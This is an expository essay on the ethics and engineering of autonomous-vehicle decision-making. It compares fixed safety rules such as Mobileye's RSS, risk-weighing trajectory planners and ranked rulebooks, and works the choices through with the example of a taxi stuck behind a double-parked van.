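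The claim that nobody crashes if everybody complies rests on a proof by induction. The cars begin at a safe distance and cannot crash while the distance stays safe. If it becomes unsafe, the formula leaves enough room for a proper response from that moment to end without a collision, with the cars either stopped or at a safe distance again. The same reasoning applies each time the distance becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof to junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and call the result "utopia." The proof also gives them a definition of fault, under which a driver who did not make the proper response is responsible for the crash.

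*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that this definition could blame a driver whose departure from the proper response helped other people. For example, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² to spare a child breaks the rule that it must never brake harder than 8 m/s². This is one drawback of setting a limit that the car behind can rely on.

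### When the assumptions are wrong

The proof depends on the values it assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that the rear car cannot know exactly how hard the front car can brake, and that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. In the example above, a front car that brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 stops in five meters less. If the rear car brakes only at its required minimum, it hits the front car at about 6 meters per second, or 23 km/h.

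*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists many ways for this to happen. The driver in front may have fitted better tires or brakes. The taxi's own brakes may be wet, worn or hot. Hills and bends reduce the braking available, and the road surface can change halfway through a stop, so two cars can both obey the rules and still end up in danger. Sensors are never perfectly accurate, so there is always some chance that a run of bad readings will cause a crash.

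Mobileye guards against sensor errors by having at least two independent systems that can each detect any object. If each misses an object once in 10,000 times, and their failures are unrelated, both miss it once in 100 million times. But failures are often related, since heavy rain can affect cameras and laser scanners at the same time. Supporters of fixed rules can fairly reply that bad perception endangers a car however it makes decisions. A system using judgment also has to guess how hard the car in front can brake, and an explicit rule at least lets people see which guess was wrong.

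Publishing the formula also let outsiders find a flaw in it. Koopman and colleagues noticed that it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose the rear car is traveling at 25 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second at constant speed, while the front car is traveling at 15 m/s and brakes immediately at 3 m/s². The formula requires a gap of about 14 meters, which places the rear car's calculated stopping point just behind the front car's. But the cars would collide before reaching those points, because the rear car gains almost 19 meters on the front car before their speeds match. The original proof covered only cases where the front car brakes harder, so Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula to cover this one.

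Some of the assumptions are moral choices. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not run into the road, because a car that planned for every possible hidden runner could hardly move. Under that assumption, a driverless taxi could pass a double-parked SUV outside a school at normal speed. A Waymo struck a child on a similar street in Santa Monica. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the assumptions to vary by place, so a regulator could require a stricter one near schools, and would know which assumption to change.

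### The price of caution

Designers can keep the proof valid by assuming the worst case, but the required gaps then grow quickly. The table below shows the effect of changing one number at a time in the earlier example. It also shows how many cars one lane can carry per hour at 20 meters per second if every car is five meters long and keeps exactly the required gap.

| Assumption | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
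|---|---|---|
| The original example | 40 m | 1,590 |
| Rear car can rely on braking at 6 m/s², not 4 | 22 m | 2,670 |
| Front car might brake at 10 m/s², not 8 | 45 m | 1,430 |
| Front car might stop instantly | 65 m | 1,020 |
| Response takes 1.5 seconds, not 0.5 | 73 m | 920 |
| Rear car can rely on only 2 m/s², as on a slippery road | 96 m | 720 |

If cars always allowed for a slippery road, the lane would carry less than half its original traffic. In practice, other drivers would also cut into the gaps, and the cars would have to drop back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a rule that makes cars block traffic is no use even if it is safe. They want regulators to set reasonable values for the numbers in the rule, with separate values for wet or icy roads and for human and robotic drivers.

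Koopman and colleagues develop that idea by proposing to divide driving conditions into many small, strictly bounded sets, such as a dry flat road or an icy hill, each with its own numbers. The car can then drive normally in good conditions, and the proof still holds within each set. The uncertainty is then about whether the car has picked the right set. This is a good solution for engineers, but it makes the rule longer, and a pedestrian cannot tell which set the car is using.

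Mobileye has also proposed putting the rules into human-driven cars. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes a driver-assistance system that uses a version of RSS to brake early when the driver gets too close. The RSS guarantee holds only when everybody complies, so such systems would bring real roads closer to meeting that condition, but only once most older cars were gone.

### From Mobileye to an industry standard

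The engineering association IEEE took up part of this approach in its standard 2846, published in April 2022. The standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave that developers must consider when building a safety model. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) lists pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles among those road users, and bases the assumptions on how they move. The standard does not require the RSS formula. It also does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and IEEE's working group states that following it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

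According to IEEE (2026), the group published a guide to applying the standard in April 2025 and an amendment, 2846a, in May 2026. The amendment covers more scenarios and road users. Jack Weast of Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, chaired the group until 2022, when Francesca Favaro of Waymo was named acting chair (IEEE, 2022). By May 2026 the group's eight voting members included Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Mobileye.

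Developers now have a shared list of what to make assumptions about, but the standard leaves the values to them. The 2025 guide explains how to look for suitable values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted regulation to set them. Without that, two taxis could both use RSS while one stays 40 meters behind the car in front and the other stays 73 meters behind. An engineer could explain the difference, but a driver trying to merge between the taxis couldn't see the reason for it.

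Researchers still use RSS widely, often as one check among several. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses it to help decide whether a car in a simulated conflict responded well enough. The paper's main standard, however, is a model of a careful driver based on a United Nations regulation for automated lane keeping. That model brakes gradually, as people do, whereas RSS switches abruptly from safe to dangerous.

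### The taxi behind the van

RSS determines whether the taxi behind the double-parked van may pull out. Suppose first that the cyclist is traveling at 6 m/s, needs a second to respond, might accelerate at 1 m/s² in that time, and can brake at 3 m/s². The following-distance formula requires a gap of about 15 meters before the taxi may pull out from a standstill. A cyclist who will have passed the taxi in three seconds is closer than that, so the taxi waits.

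Without the cyclist, the taxi would still have to wait for the oncoming car. Under RSS, two cars heading toward each other must have enough room for both to respond and stop, and the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. If the taxi's numbers are the same as in the first example and the oncoming driver brakes at 3 m/s², the taxi needs about 60 meters between itself and the oncoming car as it finishes passing the van, but it would have only about 40. It could go if the car had started 170 meters away instead of 150. If the oncoming driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond, which is more typical of a human, the car would have to start about 195 meters away.

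Nobody on the street can do these calculations, and RSS has no rule against crossing a solid line as such. Supporters of fixed rules would therefore keep the ban on crossing for the sake of the cyclist and the oncoming driver. With both RSS and the ban in place, the taxi stays where it is even after the cyclist and the car have passed.

The drawback is delay, which could be long if the van driver is carrying furniture upstairs. A supporter can answer that the delay is visible and that the city can address it by ticketing the van, providing a loading bay or repainting the line. If taxis get stuck on the same street every afternoon, the company can show the city its record of the delays and ask it to change the rule for everyone.

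That answer works less well for the people behind the taxi. Some of them will not wait, and they now have to pass two vehicles instead of one. If the taxi adds eight meters to the obstruction, a driver who pulls out as gently as the taxi would have done needs nearly seven seconds for the maneuver instead of six. The drivers who cross the line therefore take a slightly larger risk than the one the taxi avoided.

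## The case for judgment in the situation

Supporters of situational judgment start from the fact that anything a vehicle does, even waiting behind a van, makes some people safer and others less safe.

### Every path distributes risk

Even a vehicle's position within its lane affects who bears the risk. If the taxi drives 30 centimeters farther left, a cyclist on its right gets more room and an oncoming driver gets less. According to the IEAI, a Munich research institute for the ethics of AI, when a car brakes and how much distance it keeps also affect who bears the risk.

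Human drivers make these adjustments by intuition, but a motion planner has to calculate them. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, compared how almost 11,000 people in eight countries wanted autonomous vehicles to distribute risk. The answers were very similar across cultures, and in every country the vast majority departed from simply minimizing the chance of an accident. That counts against a rule that considers only the chance of a collision. But it also helps the case for rules, because a preference shared across eight countries is easier to turn into a public rule than a disputed one.

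### What rules leave out

In *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, published in The Atlantic, Patrick Lin imagines a small branch sticking out over a highway with no oncoming traffic. A human driver would drift slightly over the double yellow line and keep going. A car that follows the ban on crossing the line may stop completely, and the driver behind may run into it. Lin adds that a car that follows the law this strictly might not drive itself in daylight if a headlight were broken.

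A fixed rule can include an exception for branches, but Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, thinks such additions would never end, because vehicles keep meeting new road designs and freak accidents. Following a rule literally can also go wrong in ways its author would not think to exclude. Goodall's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, which would stop a car from braking suddenly to avoid a crash because its passengers might get whiplash.

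In another of Goodall's examples, an automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which would be a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past on the right. That works if the bus returns to its own lane, but otherwise leads to a severe off-center collision. Goodall suggests a simple score for each option $X$:

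$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Here $x$ is a possible outcome, $s(x)$ is how severe it is, and $P(x \mid X)$ is how likely it is if the car takes that option. The lowest score is best.

Suppose the severities are 8 for leaving the bridge, 5 for the head-on crash and 10 for the off-center one. If the bus has a 20 percent chance of returning to its lane, squeezing past has an expected severity of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the car should accept the head-on crash. If the chance is 60 percent, the expected severity of squeezing past falls to 4, making it the best option. A rule that always prescribed the same maneuver for oncoming vehicles would be wrong in at least one of these cases.

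The law already requires human drivers to respond to such differences, as the duty of care, Montana's reasonable-speed requirement and the *Pokora* decision show. A driver who obeyed the traffic code by waiting behind Lin's branch until somebody cut it down would be driving badly.

The law's expectations are a reason to want judgment from a machine, but they don't show that any machine has it. Lin, like De Freitas and colleagues, doubted that a machine deserves the trust people give a new driver who has passed a short test.

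Goodall's own proposal was cautious, keeping rules and using judgment to fill the gaps between them. In the first stage, cars would follow agreed principles, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury, and would brake and evade when those principles did not cover a situation. In the second, people would rate, without time pressure, how ethical various responses to real and simulated crashes were. A neural network would learn from these ratings, with the original principles remaining as boundaries. In the third, the network would explain its decisions in ordinary language.

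### A planner that distributes risk

A car that only minimizes total harm can treat people unfairly. Goodall notes that such a car would choose to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, and so would penalize people for protecting themselves.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to build fairness into path planning. Their planner generates many candidate paths, estimates the risk each path poses to each person, and sorts the paths into four levels of validity. It then scores the paths in the highest level available, follows the one with the best score, and repeats the process a moment later.

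The risk to a person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

$$R = p \times H$$

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the chance of a serious injury, which Geisslinger and colleagues estimated from US crash records. It depends on the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle of the collision and the part of the vehicle hit. The researchers deliberately left out age and gender.

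In a collision, the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 2,000-kilogram taxi hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 96 percent of the difference between their speeds, and the taxi's by about 4 percent. The collision therefore harms the cyclist far more than the taxi's passenger.

A path takes several seconds, and the chances of a collision at successive moments are not independent, so adding them up would count the same crash repeatedly. The planner instead uses each person's highest risk at any moment along the path. It then combines everyone's risks into one cost:

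$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

$J_B$ is the average risk per person, so minimizing it also minimizes total risk. $J_E$ is the average difference between two people's risks, so it penalizes paths that distribute risk unequally. $J_M$ represents the worst-off person. The weights $w$ set how much each term counts.

The last term, $J_R$, gives less weight to risks to people who are responsible for the danger. If the oncoming driver is speeding, the planner can discount the risk to that driver, but never to zero. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this would discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. They concede that software may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

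Finally, the planner has a maximum acceptable risk. It may exceed this limit only when it has no better option, and in that case it ignores comfort and travel time. Geisslinger and colleagues did not fix the limit or the weights, which they thought should come from a consensus among road users.

### Two ways past the van

Suppose the planner is choosing between two paths around the double-parked van. Path A pulls out at once, just ahead of the cyclist, and stays very close to the van to leave room for the oncoming car. It puts a risk of 0.006 on the cyclist and 0.003 on the taxi's passenger. Path B lets the cyclist go first and pulls out later, so the oncoming driver may have to brake or swerve. It puts 0.001 on the cyclist and 0.007 on the oncoming driver. All other risks are zero.

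| Test | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.009 | 0.008 | B |
| Average difference between two people | 0.0040 | 0.0047 | A |
| Highest risk to any one person | 0.006 | 0.007 | A |

Path B has the lower total risk, but path A does better on the other two tests. Suppose the planner uses only total risk and the highest individual risk, with weights of $1 - w$ and $w$. The weighted risk is then $0.009 - 0.003w$ for path A and $0.008 - 0.001w$ for path B, so the planner takes A when $w$ is more than one half. Both choices are defensible, because B exposes people to less risk overall and A avoids putting as much of it on one driver.

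Geisslinger and colleagues' version of the worst-off test is instead based on the greatest possible harm, regardless of how likely it is. The cyclist's 0.006 could be a 0.75 percent chance of harm at 0.8, and the oncoming driver's 0.007 a 1.4 percent chance of harm at 0.5. If any contact with the cyclist on path B would be gentle, this version favors B. Two engineers who both say they protect the worst-off person could therefore build taxis that choose different paths.

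These invented risks are also far too high for real traffic. In a city where drivers pass 10,000 double-parked vehicles a day, either path would lead to 80 or 90 serious injuries a day. Any sensible limit on acceptable risk would rule out both, and the taxi would wait. The limit works much like a rule, and the weights only affect the choice among the paths it allows.

### Claims of different strength

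The calculation above gives a risk the same weight whoever bears it. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative called Ethical Valence Theory. In this theory, every road user has a claim on the vehicle to be kept safe, and the claim is stronger the more a collision would injure that person. A *valence* is an extra weight that reflects what society expects for that kind of road user. A *profile* is a procedure for settling conflicts between claims. One profile favors whoever has the highest valence, unless this puts the vehicle's passenger at severe risk.

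A modest valence can change the choice at the van. If the cyclist's risks are multiplied by a valence of 1.5, the highest weighted risk rises to 0.009 on path A but stays at 0.007 on path B. The worst-off test then favors B, as total risk already did. Any valence above about 1.17 for the cyclist has this effect.

Evans and colleagues apply such weights in ordinary driving as well as in emergencies. The weights make the vehicle slow down or leave more space when it approaches somebody with a stronger claim than its passenger's. If every available action leads to a collision, one of their procedures minimizes the largest expected harm but still requires the vehicle to obey the traffic code and stay off the sidewalk, where people are not involved in the conflict.

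Even so, they deny that the vehicle makes moral judgments. They compare it to a coffee machine that decides for itself whom to serve, and serves young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, but people would still object to the discrimination, and its designers would have to prevent it. Likewise, people choose a car's valences and profiles, and should keep revising them as expectations change.

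The difficulty is choosing fair valences. Evans and colleagues mention age groups and genders as possible criteria, although they say valences should not simply reproduce social biases. Germany's ethics commission ruled out choosing between people by such features. A valence for cyclists as a group is easier to defend because they have no metal shell to protect them, but the estimate of harm already takes that into account, so adding a valence may count the same vulnerability twice.

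### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios in cities, the countryside and on highways. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were handmade to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They set all the ethical weights equal and left out responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

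Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison used the 100 highest risks for each group of people. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the ethical one put much less risk on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The simulated crashes supported this less clearly, because total harm to other road users was about the same under both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes. European Scientist reported in 2023 that the team hoped to try the algorithm in real cars.

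In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected that the planner took some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles can directly oppose one another. The choice at the van is a small example of this. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but it does not justify the weights.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that criticism and also criticizes Geisslinger and colleagues for estimating everyone's risk from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may correctly predict that it will fit, while the other driver doesn't know it is coming. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore estimated risk from each side, including how well other road users could predict the car.

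In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that gave equal weight to the risk from the car's perspective and from everyone else's accepted 7.5 to 8.7 percent more risk for the car than a planner that considered only the car's perspective. It also reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. A third planner, which considered only other people's perspectives, did worst overall because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer.

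Another follow-up, Li and Okhrin's *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), replaces hand-set weights with training. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to teach a system to drive well while keeping a similar measure of risk below a limit. During training, the penalty for risk rises whenever the system exceeds the limit. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the system practices them more often than they occur. The trained system achieved lower risk than the systems it was compared with. But to predict the movements of pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin gave the system those people's true future paths with some random error added, which is information no taxi on a real street has.

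### Practical wisdom in Bucharest

A planner can weigh risks carefully and still misunderstand what other drivers are doing. Gibea and Uszkai (2026) address this problem in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*. *Phronesis* is Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, the ability, acquired through experience, to see what a particular situation calls for. They distinguish a good driver, who is skilled, means well and follows the rules, from a wise one, who also knows what is permissible in a given place, and how and when to do it. A driver used to reacting fast in Bucharest should be gentler in Thessaloniki, where more people ride mopeds and scooters.

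Gibea and Uszkai take their cases from two roads in Bucharest. On one, three lanes widen to four, and the two on the right are for turning right. Many drivers who want to turn wait in the second lane and then cut across to the new fourth lane. Drivers in the third lane often see this as jumping the queue, and some block the way. No rule determines who has priority, and using both lanes may move more traffic. In their view, a wise driver recognizes that the situation is unclear and lets people in.

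On the other road, the straight-ahead lane later opens into additional lanes. A painted island, which drivers are not supposed to cross, separates it from the new lanes for a short distance. At rush hour, drivers cross the island anyway to make room for cars merging from the side, and everyone familiar with the junction expects this. An automated car that went around the island would obey the law but hold up the merging traffic.

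Gibea and Uszkai want cars to have *functional* wisdom, meaning that a car behaves as an idealized version of a typical local driver would. They do not think a car can be truly wise, because it cannot deliberate or act for moral reasons. Engineers would train it on examples that people had selected as wise, with advice from pedestrians and cyclists, so that it would not copy every common habit.

The cases also give some support to fixed rules. On the first road, the city eventually put up a barrier that let the second lane merge into the fourth and kept the third lane separate. This settled who had priority for everyone, including visitors, although Gibea and Uszkai warn that the barrier may work badly if traffic patterns change. They also accept that someone who breaks the convention on the second road may not know about it. A tourist who trusted the painted lines could be surprised by a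 car coming across them.

### Judgment without a formula

Many driving systems already learn from human drivers, in a method called imitation learning. Engineers record a large number of scenes $x_i$ and the path $y_i$ that the driver took in each. They then adjust the numbers $\theta$ inside a model $f_\theta$ so that its paths come as close as possible to the drivers' paths. A simple version minimizes

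$$\sum_i \lVert f_\theta(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2$$

This formula contains no term for harm, fairness or the worst-off person. But if the drivers left extra room beside cyclists who wobbled, the model will tend to do the same, even if nobody wrote a rule about wobbling or gave it a weight. Goodall describes an early example of this approach, a Carnegie Mellon University project in which a small neural network learned to steer from two minutes of human driving.

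Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a move from many specialized modules to a few large models, so that data rather than "brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. The company also uses vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can therefore relate camera images to their meaning. Waymo's example is a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision. The same wave can mean that the taxi should come forward or that the car behind it should go around, depending on where the officer is looking and what is blocking the road.

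Even the strictest rulebook would require a car to obey a police officer's gestures, and the car needs judgment to interpret them. This is a strong argument against a system with no judgment, but a weaker one for letting the car decide whose safety counts more. A supporter of fixed rules can let a model interpret the officer's gesture and still forbid the car to cross a solid line on its own initiative.

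In 2014, Goodall identified two drawbacks of learned judgment. A model may copy what people do, such as pushing another car into oncoming traffic to save themselves, instead of what they think is right. And because a neural network's decisions come without explanations, a manufacturer could train one to favor the car's own passengers, and outsiders might find out only from years of crash statistics. Waymo accepts that a single network running from camera to steering wheel would be hard to understand, and has a separate system check each planned path. It is also unclear whether anyone can test a model's judgment well enough to rely on it.

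### Weights chosen beforehand

Goodall also pointed out that even in an emergency, an automated car follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years earlier. The weights in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, the valences for cyclists and the risk limit in Li and Okhrin's training were also set in advance, and engineers choose the recordings for a learned model before the taxi reaches the van. A critic can therefore argue that all these systems rely on precommitment and that their "judgment" is just a very long rule.

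The critic is right that people settle something beforehand in every case, though a weight settles less than a ban does. The useful difference is how finely each adjusts the response to the situation. The ban only distinguishes streets with a solid line from streets without one. A planner might distinguish 200 distances to the oncoming car, 80 speeds for that car, 50 positions of the cyclist and 30 speeds for the cyclist, which makes 24 million situations. A ban with a few exceptions would fall in between.

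Responding to small differences in a situation lets a car steer around Lin's branch, but it also makes the car harder to predict. Suppose the taxi's planner in the van example gives 60 percent of the weight to the highest individual risk. Path A then scores 0.0072 and path B scores 0.0074, where lower is better, so the taxi pulls out ahead of the cyclist. If its estimate of the cyclist's risk on path A rises from 0.006 to 0.0063, a difference the cyclist cannot see, the taxi lets the cyclist go first.

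A supporter of judgment can reply that a planner should treat being hard to predict as a danger in itself. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner did this to some extent. It accelerated into a narrow gap to merge when other drivers could predict the car well, and slowed down to take a larger gap farther back when they could not. But the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of how people predict an automated car are still at an early stage. A taxi would have to estimate the uncertainty of a cyclist it had never encountered, in the second or two before pulling out.

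## The case for ranked rules with stated exceptions

Cyclists find it hard to share a street with a taxi that pulls out or waits depending on a difference they cannot see, but a taxi that never leaves its lane will sometimes hit people it could have missed. Supporters of ranked rules would set both the rules and the grounds for breaking them in advance, and would publish those grounds. The taxi would still have to judge whether one of the grounds applies, but it could not add a new one.

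### An order already in the law

Ford has a corporate policy of always following the law. Gerdes told Stanford HAI that his work with Ford's engineers began by asking whether the policy applies to automated driving, and when, if ever, a car may ethically break a traffic law. D'Amato and colleagues answer by treating driving as a social contract. Its terms include the traffic code, but also appeals court decisions, instructions to juries and legal defenses. Taken together, they think, these already put a driver's obligations in order:

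1. The car keeps a strict duty of care to each road user. It may not breach the duty it owes one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. It actively avoids harm, even if that means setting aside part of the traffic code.
3. It follows the traffic code.

The second principle overrides the third only when four conditions hold. Breaking the rule must be necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision. The car must be unable to avoid the collision while obeying the rules. It must predict that obeying would lead to greater harm. And the maneuver must not breach the duty of care to anyone else. For example, a car could exceed the speed limit to escape a side impact that braking would not prevent.

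"Harm" here means any collision, so the car never has to compare the severity of injuries. D'Amato and colleagues also require that every motion plan end with the car expected to be back within the traffic code or in a safe fallback. Otherwise, a car that plans ten seconds ahead might swerve around a pedestrian and hit a truck in the eleventh second.

The third principle treats explicit and ambiguous rules differently. The car obeys an explicit rule unless the four conditions hold, so it may not speed just because other drivers do. Where the code uses words like "practicable" or "when safe to do so," the car may choose a maneuver that helps it or other people get moving, if the risk is not unreasonable. It may also ask a human to interpret the situation.

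D'Amato and colleagues concede that this strictness will reduce mobility somewhat. But it also gives a legislature more control over machines than it has over people. If the legislature lowers a speed limit, every compliant car slows down. Raising a pointless rule with the regulator is slower than quietly ignoring it, but it lets the public take part.

### The necessity defense

The conditions for breaking a rule come from the necessity defense, in which a defendant admits breaking the law but argues that nothing else would have prevented a greater harm. In *People v. Morris* (1987), a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, Judge Yegan wrote that nobody can be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code." Texas has written the defense into its criminal code, while courts developed it in some other states.

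Florida's standard jury instructions set six conditions. The defendant must have reasonably believed there was a danger, and must not have intentionally caused it. The danger must have threatened significant harm to the defendant or somebody else, and it must have been real and imminent. The defendant must have had no other reasonable way to avoid the danger, and must have broken the law to avoid it. The harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused.

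D'Amato and colleagues leave out the condition about causing the danger. A taxi that created an emergency might lose the defense in court, but they think it should still break a traffic rule to avoid injuring someone. Under the last condition, a court would weigh harms, but they ask only whether there will be a collision. A car that swerves into a space it cannot see into would probably fail the test because the harm it might cause is unknown, and a court could call the swerve negligent.

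Other exceptions come from appeals courts. Texas requires drivers to stay in one lane "as nearly as practical," and a court there has addressed a case like Lin's example of the branch over the highway. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court said that a driver commits no offense by prudently leaving the lane somewhat to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. But the ruling applies only in Texas, and few traffic violations reach an appeals court. The list of exceptions available to a developer therefore differs between states and has many gaps.

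### Keeping other people out of it

Suppose a pedestrian steps into a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close to the taxi for it to stop. If the oncoming lane is empty, the four conditions hold and the taxi may cross the line. If a car is coming, the taxi must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian at whatever speed remains.

Gerdes argues that drivers who meet their obligations should be able to travel safely, so the taxi should resolve the conflict with the person who created it, "without dragging anybody else into it." D'Amato and colleagues cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who argued in one of the first academic papers on the trolley problem that saving more people does not justify violating someone's rights. Like Smith, they also doubt that a car can predict how badly an impact will hurt people.

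The person who created the emergency may be a four-year-old, so fault cannot be the whole justification. The argument is stronger if it rests on the oncoming driver's right not to be used to resolve someone else's emergency, whoever caused it.

A harder problem is that the principle forbids near misses as well as crashes. The taxi may not bring an uninvolved person inside its duty-of-care envelope, the minimum distance it must keep from that person, even if they would not collide. Suppose the envelope is one meter and swerving would leave 70 centimeters between the taxi and the oncoming car. The taxi must then hit the pedestrian, although the most likely result of swerving is that nobody gets hurt. Geisslinger's risk-weighing planner could accept that risk. A jury might well excuse a human driver who took it, which would make the scheme stricter than the defense it comes from. D'Amato and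 colleagues accept that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome. Much therefore depends on the size of the envelope, which somebody has to choose.

### Rulebooks

The Ford scheme has only a few ranks. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe a way to rank as many rules as a developer needs. They developed it at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, for its own vehicles.

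In a *rulebook*, each rule scores a complete outcome, including what everyone else on the road does. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. If every violation scored 1, a car that had to exceed the limit briefly would have no reason to slow down again. Their score for hitting a person is the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so a car that cannot avoid the collision still brakes.

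The ranking can be partial. One rule may outrank another, two may be equal, or the rulebook may leave them unranked. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ when

$$\text{for every rule } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher rule } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

In words, wherever $x$ does worse on one rule, it must do better on a more important one. If the rules form a single ranked list, the car compares two paths on the top rule and moves to the next only if they tie, as in alphabetical order. In a weighted sum, by contrast, a large enough saving in time can outweigh any fixed penalty for crossing a line.

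Censi and colleagues tested how much the ranking matters by making a car's planner believe that two vehicles had appeared about 12 meters ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly toward the car. The car was doing 9.5 meters per second and could brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 meters to stop. When one rule covered all collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by a third party, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there, which was on the wrong side of the road.

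This matches the Ford principle of leaving uninvolved people out, but for a different reason. A ranking by fault protects the oncoming driver, but it also protects the company from lawsuits, and here it produced the faster crash. This is partly why the company should not choose the ranking alone. Censi and colleagues say that rules and priorities on safety and liability should come from national and global regulation after public debate, with manufacturers free to settle the rest.

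### The van under both schemes

Under the Ford principles, the taxi stays behind the double-parked van even after the cyclist and the oncoming car have gone, because the code forbids crossing the line on this street and no collision is imminent.

If the code instead let drivers cross to avoid an "obstruction," such as the van, the taxi could go after waiting for the cyclist, who would otherwise come inside the duty-of-care envelope, and then probably for the oncoming car. So a difference of one phrase in the code could make the same taxi behave in opposite ways on identical streets in two cities.

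A rulebook could produce either result. Suppose it has three rules. The first requires a two-second gap to every other road user, and its score is how many seconds short the taxi falls. The second counts seconds spent over the line, and the third counts seconds of delay. The scores below use the original example's speeds and distances, plus three invented figures: the taxi spends four seconds over the line, the cyclist has half a second to spare if the taxi goes first, and the van leaves after ten minutes.

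| Path | Short of a safe gap | Over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now, ahead of the cyclist | 1.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Go after the cyclist | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Go after the cyclist and the car | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Stay until the van leaves | 0 | 0 | 600 |

If the safe gap ranks first, the top two paths rank below the bottom two, whatever the order of the other rules. If the line ranks above delay, the taxi stays. If delay ranks above the line, the taxi goes after 11 seconds. If the rulebook leaves those two rules unranked, either path is acceptable and the company can choose. The dispute between strict obedience and a little flexibility is therefore about the order of two rules, which a city could decide and publish.

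But if the rule against delay ranked above the rule against crossing the line, the taxi would cross the line to save a single second, which is absurd. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) addresses this by giving each rule a threshold below which all paths count as equally good. If delay counted only after a minute, the taxi would not cross to pass a van that was about to leave, but it would have to guess how long the van was going to stay.

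Staying in its lane can also make a car pass too close to an obstacle. In another of Censi and colleagues' experiments, a car had barely enough room to pass a stationary vehicle without leaving its lane. It stayed in the lane when lane keeping ranked above clearance, and crossed the line when clearance ranked higher.

Learned systems can use such rankings too. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024) describes a driving agent whose training rewards come partly from a rulebook that changes with the situation. The agent trained first on ordinary driving and then on situations, such as a blocked lane, where it had to break a rule to proceed.

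### Waymo's checking layer

Waymo's system, as the company described it in August 2026, combines learned judgment with fixed limits. A learned model proposes paths. According to Waymo, a separate onboard layer checks each path against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

A neural network normally represents a street as a long list of numbers that no person can read. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents a model that also produces an explicit description of the street, with objects, their attributes, and a map of the lanes. This lets a checker test whether a path crosses a line or comes too close to a cyclist. Judgment remains useful in choosing the path. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the model can suggest turning around even if the next lane is physically clear.

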